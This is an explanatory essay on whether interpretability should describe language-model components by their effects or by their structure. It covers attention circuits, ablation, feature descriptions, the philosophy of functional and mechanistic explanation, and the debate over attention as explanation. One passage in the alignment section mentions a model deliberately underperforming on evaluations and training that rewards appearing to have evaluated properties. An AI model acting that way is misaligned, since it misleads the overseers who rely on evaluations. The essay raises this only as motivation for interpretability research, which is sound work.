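# Should interpretability for alignment explain model components by their effects or by their structure?

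## Two ways to describe a part of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. In practice, researchers break the network into components, the parts they want to explain, and try to work out what each one does.

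A description of what a component does can be about its structure or its effects. A structural description covers how the component computes: its weights, its connections, what it reads and the steps it follows. An effect description covers what the component changes in the model's output or in later components. A researcher can have either description without the other, and two researchers who describe the same component in these different ways can disagree about which components matter. To see how this happens, the reader needs to know the basics of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

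### From text to a prediction

A language model's basic task is next-token prediction. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes training as this task repeated on sequences sampled from a large body of text. To produce a paragraph, software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

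Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every component reads from and adds to. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix and writes by adding the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and lets layers influence one another only through what they add to it.

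Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The resulting number scales a fixed vector, which the layer adds to the stream. Only attention layers move information between positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, which the softmax function converts into a probability. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by e², or about 7.4.

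The final vector is the sum of everything the components have written, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. This is a simplification, because a normalisation step just before the unembedding divides the stream by a measure of its size, which depends on all the components together. The terms add up to the logit only if the researcher fixes the divisor at the value it had in the run under study, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do in *The Hydra Effect*.

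### The attention head

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. A head's computation has two parts.

The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets where the head looks. It compares the vector at the current position i with the vector at each position j up to and including i, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

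Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at the two positions, W_QK is a learned matrix and d is the head's inner dimension, often 64 or 128. The weights A are the head's attention pattern.

The OV circuit ("output" and "value") sets what the head writes once it has looked. It passes each vector through a second learned matrix, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

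outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_OV)

With the normalisation fixed and its constants absorbed into the matrices, the head's own contribution to the logit of a token t is a dot product between its output at the last position, n, and the token's column uₜ in the unembedding matrix:

contribution = outputₙ · uₜ = Σⱼ Aₙⱼ (xⱼ W_OV · uₜ)

The dot product measures how far the output points along the token's direction. An output at right angles to that direction contributes nothing, however long it is.

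Elhage and colleagues write that where a head attends is "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it. In their thought experiment, a model with attention layers but no MLP layers runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second keeps those patterns fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The OV circuit of one head just copies a token, while its QK circuit finds the token to copy by matching the vowel sounds at the ends of lines of verse.

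An account of one half can therefore miss what most needs explaining. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". An earlier tracing method, which froze the attention patterns, had shown a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. The link was real but explained very little, because it didn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. When the researchers decomposed the QK side, they found two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. They then removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from the QK circuits of the relevant heads, and the model began to produce generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

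### An example with two heads

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between where an attention head attends and what it writes. Suppose the prompt is "The parcel is for Anna. Please hand it to", the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the direction for the answer "Anna" is (1, 0). Two heads attend from the last position to earlier tokens. Any attention they don't give to "Anna" goes to tokens that their OV circuits map to the zero vector.

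| | Attention on "Anna" | OV circuit's result for "Anna" | What the head writes | Logits added to "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | (0, 5) | (0, 4.5) | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | (6.67, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

Head 1 attends to the name three times as much as head 2 but adds nothing to the answer, so it would rank first by attention to the name and head 2 would rank first by effect on the answer. The two rankings can also differ in real models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones a task depended on, and removing some prominent heads caused hardly any loss in performance.

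But Head 1 still writes (0, 4.5) into the stream, and a later component may read it. Whether that counts as an effect depends on what one means by "effect".

### What "structure" and "effect" can mean

In its narrowest sense, structure means the weight matrices and which components read what others write. Training fixes these, so they are the same for every prompt. Single weights mean little in isolation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A useful description of the weights therefore has to follow a whole path, for example from an input token through an attention head to the logits.

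Researchers also use "structure" to mean which tokens a head attends to. An attention pattern records one run of the model and changes with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention patterns and the functions of heads as "two complementary perspectives" on the same circuits. That seems right as long as nobody infers one from the other, which would lead to a badly wrong conclusion about head 1.

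Structure can also mean the algorithm, the sequence of steps that the weights carry out. Two systems may perform the same task by different algorithms, so success at the task does not reveal which one a system uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Such an algorithm usually belongs to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour of the whole model. (The word has a narrower meaning in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", which are the two halves of one head.) *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that single neurons and heads often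 don't have a single function, so the natural unit for an algorithm may not be a part that an engineer would name.

A component's effect can be direct or total. The dot product above gives the direct effect, which is the component's own contribution to the output. McGrath and colleagues define it as the change in the logit when we change the component's output and hold every other component at its original value. The total effect is the change in the logit when the later components can respond.

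Researchers usually measure total effects by ablation, replacing a component's output with zero or with an average over many inputs. Zeros are cruder because they can push the model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Activation patching instead replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

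Now suppose that a later head uses head 1's output to locate the name, and adds 1.5 to the logit for "Anna". Ablating head 1 lowers that logit by 1.5, although head 1's direct effect is zero. Suppose also that when head 2 is ablated, another head raises its own contribution by 1.6. Ablating head 2 then lowers the logit by only 0.4. By total effect, head 1 again ranks above head 2, although no weight in either head has changed. These numbers are made up, but McGrath and colleagues observed this sort of compensation, called self-repair, in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

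A component's causal role, which goes beyond both measurements, is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole system, given how the other parts are organised. Head 1's causal role is to mark the name for a later head. A single ablation would not establish this, because a researcher would have to find the later head and check that it reads the mark. Describing a causal role therefore includes describing some of the connections between components, and philosophers dispute how much of the mechanism such an explanation can leave out.

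### What makes a component activate

A third kind of description is also very common. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a component most strongly, and describe what those passages have in common. This kind of description doesn't fit neatly under either effects or structure.

They apply this mainly to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. The word is confusing because, as Williams and colleagues note, authors use it both for the direction inside the model and for the thing in the world that the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

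In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such descriptions leave out. One feature they studied responds mainly to text about business and financial competition, but amplifying it pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. It takes both facts to suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

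They then used two tests to compare descriptions of thousands of features from four models. In the first, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more. In the second, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think", and a judge model had to pick out the resulting texts from three sets using only the description. Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the first test, while those based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the second, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds gave the best results overall.

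A description of what activates a component, such as a list of passages that activate a feature, gives a correlation. It doesn't describe the component's effects and can be a poor guide to them. It also isn't structural yet, because it doesn't show which weights pick out those passages or by what steps. It becomes structural when someone supplies the computation behind the activation, as Kamath and colleagues did for the heads that found "Sally".

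Probes have the same limitation. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Its success shows that the activations contain this information, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, including in untested situations. Sharkey and colleagues argue that studying inputs and outputs alone may not reveal all dangerous behaviours. One of their examples is a model that deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. This concern is greater when training rewards a model for appearing to have the properties being evaluated. They think some uses of interpretability don't require a deep explanation, since a correlation that flags suspicious activity can help an auditor decide where to look.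 Predicting behaviour in new situations requires more, because an effect measured on one set of prompts may not hold on others.

Elhage and colleagues give a small example in which structure allows such a prediction. In a model with a single attention layer, one head may help to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes it attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives only the vector for "keep", with no information about which word the head is attending from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Anyone with the weights can derive both errors without running the model on those phrases, whereas measuring the head's effects on only the two correct idioms would show only that it helps.

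The model in that case has no MLP layers, but the full table for one of its OV circuits still has about 2.5 billion entries, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. They say the algorithm is no longer mysterious, but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

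## Functional and mechanistic explanation in philosophy

Biologists and psychologists faced a similar choice long before language models existed. A physiologist can explain what the heart does for the body, or how its muscle and valves do it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about how these two kinds of explanation fit together. Some think an account of what the parts do can be a complete explanation, while others think it is incomplete until someone adds the structural details.

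### Functions as contributions to a capacity

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are effects of the heart, but most people would call only pumping its function, and a theory of functions has to explain the difference.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that earlier theories had failed because they used a part's function to explain why the part is there. The philosopher Carl Hempel, for instance, had asked whether one could deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates. One can't, because an artificial pump would also circulate the blood. Cummins proposed instead that functions explain the abilities of the larger system the part belongs to.

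His clearest example is an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker can perform one simpler task, and because the workers perform those tasks in a certain order. A worker does many other things during the day, but his function on the line is the task that helps to explain what the line as a whole can do. Cummins turned this into a definition. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do G, when two conditions hold:

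- x is able to do F in s;
- the analysis is a good explanation of how s can do G, and it relies partly on x's ability to do F.

The heart's function is to pump, relative to the usual analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. The sound it makes plays no part in that analysis. But if psychologists explained some state of mind partly by the sound of a person's heartbeat, Cummins would accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker relative to their explanation.

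The definition seems too broad, because someone could also analyse the noise of the circulatory system and conclude that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound. Cummins answered that some analyses explain much more than others. An analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole, when they differ from it in kind, and when more of the explanation comes from how the parts are organised. The noise analysis does badly on all three criteria, because it only adds small noises into a bigger one. Cummins admitted that these criteria draw no sharp boundary, and that talk of functions loses its point gradually as analyses do worse on them.

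A function in Cummins's sense is a component's causal role, so an ablation result alone doesn't establish it. Cummins also holds that an analysis explains more when the component abilities are simpler than the ability being explained, and this applies to networks too. Saying that a model can name capital cities because one of its layers "names capital cities" only attributes the same ability to a smaller part of the model.

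### Functions and selection

Another tradition, the selected-effect view, defines a part's function by its history. The function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Larry Wright gave an early version of this view in 1973, and Ruth Millikan defined "proper functions" in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, so thumping is not a function of the heart, regardless of what someone is trying to explain.

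The two views also disagree about a diseased heart that can no longer pump. On the selected-effect view, the heart still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it. Under Cummins's definition, it doesn't have that function because it can't pump.

Cummins thought that natural selection could not explain a part's presence by its effects. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, restates his point: a structure can't perform any function until it is already there. Cummins's biological example was the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, although they face the opposite problem with water. He inferred that the process that puts the organ there does not depend on what the organ does. Mutation changes the genetic plan blindly, and selection can only remove plans that turn out badly. Defenders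 of selected effects can accept all of this and reply that removing those plans is enough, since it explains why the surviving animals have hearts that pump.

Different notions of function can suit different purposes. Millikan treats exaptations, traits that now have a use they were not selected for, as a variety of what she calls "Cummins functions".

Both notions carry over to neural networks, but gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how it affects the model's error, whereas mutation is blind to its effects. That weakens Cummins's objection. The selected effect of an attention head would be whatever it contributed during training that lowered the error. To identify that effect, a researcher would need evidence about training, such as copies of the model saved at different stages. Ablation on a finished model shows only what the head contributes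 now, on the chosen prompts, and that contribution may never have lowered the error during training.

### Entities, activities and organisation

Biologists usually go on to ask how a part does what it does. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives an influential account of the mechanisms they are looking for, defining them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting and a finishing condition. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. Organisation covers where the entities are, how they are oriented, and the order and timing of their activities.

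One of their examples is a signal between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The binding depends on the structure and electric charge of the molecule and the receptor, and the drifting works only if the cells are close together. In the notation A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and an explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

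Machamer and colleagues define functions as the roles that entities and activities play in a mechanism. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood and so help the rest of the circulatory system deliver oxygen and nutrients. Their account is close to Cummins's, but they think an adequate description must include both entities and activities, because in the sciences they discuss, every activity is the activity of some entity, and the entity's properties determine what it can do.

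In a 2007 book, Craver added standards for judging such explanations. *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* (Barberis, 2013) lists Craver's tests for whether a supposed part is real. A real part should have a stable cluster of properties, hold up under different experiments and theories, be usable for intervening on other parts, and be physiologically plausible. In a neural network, these tests would cast doubt on a direction in activation space that only one method can find and that researchers can alter without changing anything else.

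Craver also distinguished how complete an explanation is from how well it is supported, and *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) adopts this distinction. A description may be a sketch with gaps or a complete model, and it may describe how something could work or how it actually works. For example, a researcher might write out a full algorithm for a task that the network performs differently, or correctly identify two of the network's steps and leave the rest unspecified.

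### The argument that functional analyses are sketches

A functional analysis of the kind Cummins described describes what a system's parts do and how their activities fit together, but often not what the parts are. Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that such analyses are sketches of mechanisms, which become full mechanistic explanations once the missing structural details are filled in. Piccinini concludes in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* that psychological explanation is not distinct from neuroscientific explanation, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

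Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs the core of the argument in three steps:

1. Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation represent the same kind of dependency. In both, behaviour depends on events inside the organism, and those events involve its parts.
2. If two explanations represent the same kind of dependency, they are explanations of the same kind.
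3. So functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are explanations of the same kind.

Most of the dispute concerns step 1. A functional analysis seems to represent only the events and leave out the objects involved. Piccinini and Craver reply that objects and events depend on each other, so a description of the events alone is an incomplete description of the mechanism. Rumana points out that this reply must also assume that things which depend on each other can't be separated in an explanation. The critics agree that pumping requires something that pumps, but they deny that an explanation which mentions only the pumping must therefore be incomplete.

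Step 2 is weaker than the view Piccinini and Craver seem to hold, that explanations are of the same kind if *and only if* they represent the same kind of dependency. The stronger version would rule out other ways of sorting explanations, such as by the mathematics they use, and Rumana's reconstruction doesn't depend on it. She also sets aside their claim that functional analysis is an unfinished version of mechanistic explanation and never the other way round.

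Barberis disputes that claim by appealing to a trade-off. A model that covers many different systems has to leave out details in which they differ, so a scientist can't always have both generality and precision. If mechanists value generality, then a functional analysis that gives up detail for it is not a defective explanation. If they don't, functional analysis has different aims from mechanistic explanation and is not a kind of it. Bantegnie (2022), in *Psychology and Neuroscience*, objects to the form of Piccinini and Craver's argument. Their claim that functional analyses are sketches is about what psychologists produce, but they support it with claims about what psychologists ought to produce.

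Weiskopf defends psychological models in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*. One of his examples is Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, in which a central executive works with separate components for visual and spatial material and for speech sounds. Weiskopf counts such models as causal explanations because they divide a capacity among interacting components and can capture real causes. But the components need not correspond to any part a neuroscientist would identify in the brain. He claims these models are independent in two ways, since psychologists can use their own categories and explanations in those categories can be adequate by themselves.

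If Weiskopf is right, a researcher could explain a language model's behaviour with components that don't match any single neuron, head or layer. The researcher would still have to show that these components cause the behaviour, not just that the description fits the model's outputs.

### Sternberg's memory search

The psychologist Saul Sternberg published an experiment in 1969 that has become a test case for this dispute. Participants received a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if it had not.

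If people compare the test number with the remembered numbers one at a time, they might stop at the first match or always go through the whole list. With a list of five, and a match equally likely at each place, people who stop at a match would need three comparisons on average when the number was on the list and five when it was not, so "yes" answers should be faster. People who always go through the whole list would need five comparisons either way. Sternberg found equal response times and concluded that people check every entry, even after they have found a match.

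Lawrence Shapiro used this experiment to argue against Piccinini and Craver in 2017. Sternberg's explanation describes an order of events and doesn't mention the brain. It seems to fully explain why "no" took no longer than "yes", and information about neurons would not improve it.

Rumana concedes the point and narrows the argument by distinguishing two kinds of question. Some questions are about a general type of behaviour, such as how people search their memory. A functional analysis may be enough to answer these, because the same sequence of events can occur in people whose brains differ in detail. Other questions are about a single case and involve a contrast. One can explain why Socrates died rather than lived by saying that his drink contained poison, leaving out nearly everything else. Sternberg's question also involved a contrast, between the actual response time and a longer one.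 Rumana thinks the mechanism-sketch argument fails for both kinds of question.

Rumana thinks it survives for questions about a single event that ask for everything that made a difference to that event. A full explanation of one participant's pull on the lever would have to include both the search and the brain that carried it out. Rumana notes that scientists with limited resources can't meet this standard. But it fits mechanists' stated aims, since Craver and his colleagues often want to explain every feature of a phenomenon.

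Researchers ask all of these questions about language models. Activation patching between prompts about France and Italy answers the contrastive question of why a model says Paris rather than Rome, so it misses whatever the two prompts share. How language models in general retrieve capitals is a question about a type of behaviour, and an answer that included one model's exact weights would apply only to that model. Someone investigating why one model gave one dangerous answer may want to know everything that contributed, and would then need the weights and connections as well.

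The philosophical debate does not carry over directly to interpretability. Sternberg's explanation is functional in the philosophers' sense because it leaves out the brain. But it does much more than describe effects, because it gives the steps of a search, and an account of a component's steps is part of a structural description of a network. The philosophers who defend functional explanation are therefore defending accounts of organised steps. Their arguments do not support a bare list of what changes when researchers remove each component.

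Rumana's own objection is that a functional analysis explains how people manage to answer correctly, and what counts as correct depends on the task. This objection doesn't rely on leaving the brain out. In Sternberg's experiment, marks on paper stood for digits, the digits denoted numbers, the test number was or wasn't on the list, and the instructions made one lever the right one. The participants' mental steps had to line up with this structure. If the task exists independently of the brain that performs it, then functional analysis represents something that a description of the brain alone leaves out, and step 1 is false. If a task is only what some mechanism does or has evolved to do, the argument stands. Rumana doesn't try to settle which view of tasks is right. For a trained network, the worry is practical, because we can't tell which answers are correct from a complete account of the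 weights alone.

### Functional organisation in neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this literature to AI. They object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which developers use separate explanation tools for separate situations. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a classifier's decision to show which features of the input mattered. That can help a user judge the decision, but it doesn't show how the system works as a whole or what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. To understand these, they say, researchers need to identify the system's functional organisation, which they define as the organised activities of its functionally relevant components.

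Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, and sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to. One family seemed to detect curves. The team then traced the weights back from these neurons to the input and found that earlier layers detected simple edges, combined them into lines and early curves, and combined those into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences.

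The team also tested whether the neurons detected particular curved objects instead. Using artificial images, they found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test. It shows that the described steps are enough to produce the responses, but a different algorithm might also have produced similar ones. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses these steps therefore comes mainly from tracing its weights.

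Their account favours explaining components by both their effects and their structure. Researchers find a component by what it does, then look for the connections that enable it to do that. The explanation need not describe every parameter.

They argue that the effort matters for safety because developers can't test a system on every possible input, so they need to know enough about its organisation to anticipate its failures. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone because some of its neurons respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This is good evidence for looking inside the model but weaker evidence for full structural description, because knowing what activated the neurons was enough to make sense of the failure, without knowing how they computed their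 response.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the network itself, not the larger system that picks tokens, calls tools or connects several models. This limits the use of such explanations for alignment, because people interact with whole systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanations of single models may reveal little about systems in which many AI agents interact.

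An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. The explanation "the pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it" describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. Similarly, an explanation of a network is not ontic if its "features" are only convenient labels that correspond to nothing in the model.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and with general laws. The law "All metals expand when heated" covers the expansion of a metal rod, but the mechanism is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. They also exclude explanations by purpose, again using the heart as their example. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood does not describe the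 chambers, valves and muscle that do the pumping. This excludes selected-effect functions as mechanistic explanations. A Cummins function could still be one step in an acceptable explanation if the explanation also describes how the part performs it.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. "This head copies names" is falsifiable if it implies that the head will copy names the researcher hasn't tried. "This head helps with language" is hard to falsify because it is compatible with almost any observation.

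A list of ablation results doesn't meet these conditions, because it doesn't describe the steps between a component and the output. A printout of the weights also fails to meet them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers already know a network completely at that level and still don't understand it. In their view, an explanation has to compress what it explains into something a person can grasp.

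Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations on the inputs in question. An explanation can therefore predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong algorithm. This is the clearest argument for structure in the philosophical literature on interpretability, though it is about what should count as "mechanistic", and they say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful.

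### One true decomposition or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They give the example of sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Changing an autoencoder's settings can split one feature into several narrower ones. Many in the field take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues think there may be no true set.

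Williams and colleagues argue from the practice of biology. A physiologist may treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in a larger process, while a cell biologist explains the same firing by channels that open and close in the membrane. Both describe mechanisms, at different levels, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of one system for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

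They also object to a sharp contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Evidence about outputs can support a structural claim, because the right behavioural experiment can distinguish between algorithms, as Sternberg's did with response times. For language models, they suggest looking at unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms should fail in different ways.

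Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right level of precision depends on what an explanation is for, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it first appears. A coarse feature may be enough to suppress an unwanted behaviour, while predicting which new inputs will trigger that behaviour may require several finer features and the weights that connect them. Pluralism allows both descriptions, but each has to be tested against its own purpose. The coarse description fails if altering the feature leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the finer one fails if its predictions about new inputs are wrong.

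## What attention patterns show and what they leave out

An attention pattern is the easiest evidence to collect about a head, because the model computes the weights on every run and a researcher can display them over the text as a heatmap. Many researchers used to read these heatmaps as explanations. If a model classified a film review as negative and put most of its attention on the word "waste", they took "waste" to be the reason. This assumes that the words receiving the most attention are the ones that changed the output, and two papers in 2019 disagreed about whether that assumption holds.

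### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Each network had a single attention step near the end that took a weighted average of the summaries at all the words, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

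They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter. These measures included the gradient, or how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and the change in output when they deleted the word. The agreement was weak. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient averaged about 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.5 and 0.8. The recurrent network probably lowered the agreement because its summary at "waste" also contains information about surrounding words, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone.

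They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. To test this, they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them randomly often made little difference. They then searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network's score was 0.01 with both. The notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words in these notes changed the prediction, probably because those words settle the diagnosis.

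Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights without using those parameters, and had done so separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so, as expected, many sets of weights gave the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

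They ran four tests of their own. In one, they froze attention at equal weights for all words. This barely affected performance on two news datasets (on one, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 0.964 to 0.960), so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points. For some texts the weights varied considerably between runs, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are less surprising.

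The other two tests are more informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original network's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, the simple network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. They then trained a second full network to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four remaining datasets. But when they gave weights from such networks to the simple network, its score fell from 0.753 to 0.503 on diabetes and from 0.905 to 0.700 on film reviews. The new weights worked as well as the original ones only on the anaemia records.

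Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches how the network reached its output. The two papers agree more about faithful explanation than their titles suggest, since both found that a network can give the same answers with quite different attention. According to a 2022 overview of the debate, cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the usefulness of attention as an explanation also depends heavily on the task.

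These experiments were a favourable case for heatmaps because the networks had one attention step, just before the output. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and other components process most of what those heads write before it reaches the output.

### Weighting attention by what it moves

A head's output is the sum of Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_OV) over earlier positions, so an attention weight is only one of two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product instead:

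‖Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ W_OV‖

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions and learns partly by filling in missing words. Earlier research had found that BERT's heads give very high attention to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage, although changing those attention weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors the heads took from separators were short. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06).

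This fits an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when no other token is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere, and putting it on a token with a short vector adds little to the output. A heatmap would still make the separator look like the most important token in the passage.

Common words also had short vectors. Vector length rose with a word's rarity (correlation 0.75), but attention did not (0.06).

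Kobayashi and colleagues also checked their measure against human judgement. They trained a model to translate German into English, used it to infer which German word corresponded to each English word, and compared the results with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using the lengths of the weighted vectors. The latter was lower than the error rate of one of the two dedicated alignment programs in the comparison.

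The measure still leaves out direction. In the two-head example at the start, head 1 writes a vector of length 4.5 and head 2 writes one of length 2, so this measure also ranks head 1 first, even though its output is at right angles to the answer. To find out what a head moved, and not just how much, a researcher has to look at the contents of the vector.

### Three heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine patterns and contents together. It finds passages on which a head is especially active and shows where the head attends. It can then break down a single attention score into pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from (the query) and one at the position it attends to (the key). It can similarly break down what the head copies from the key position to the query position. The researchers used HeadVis on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

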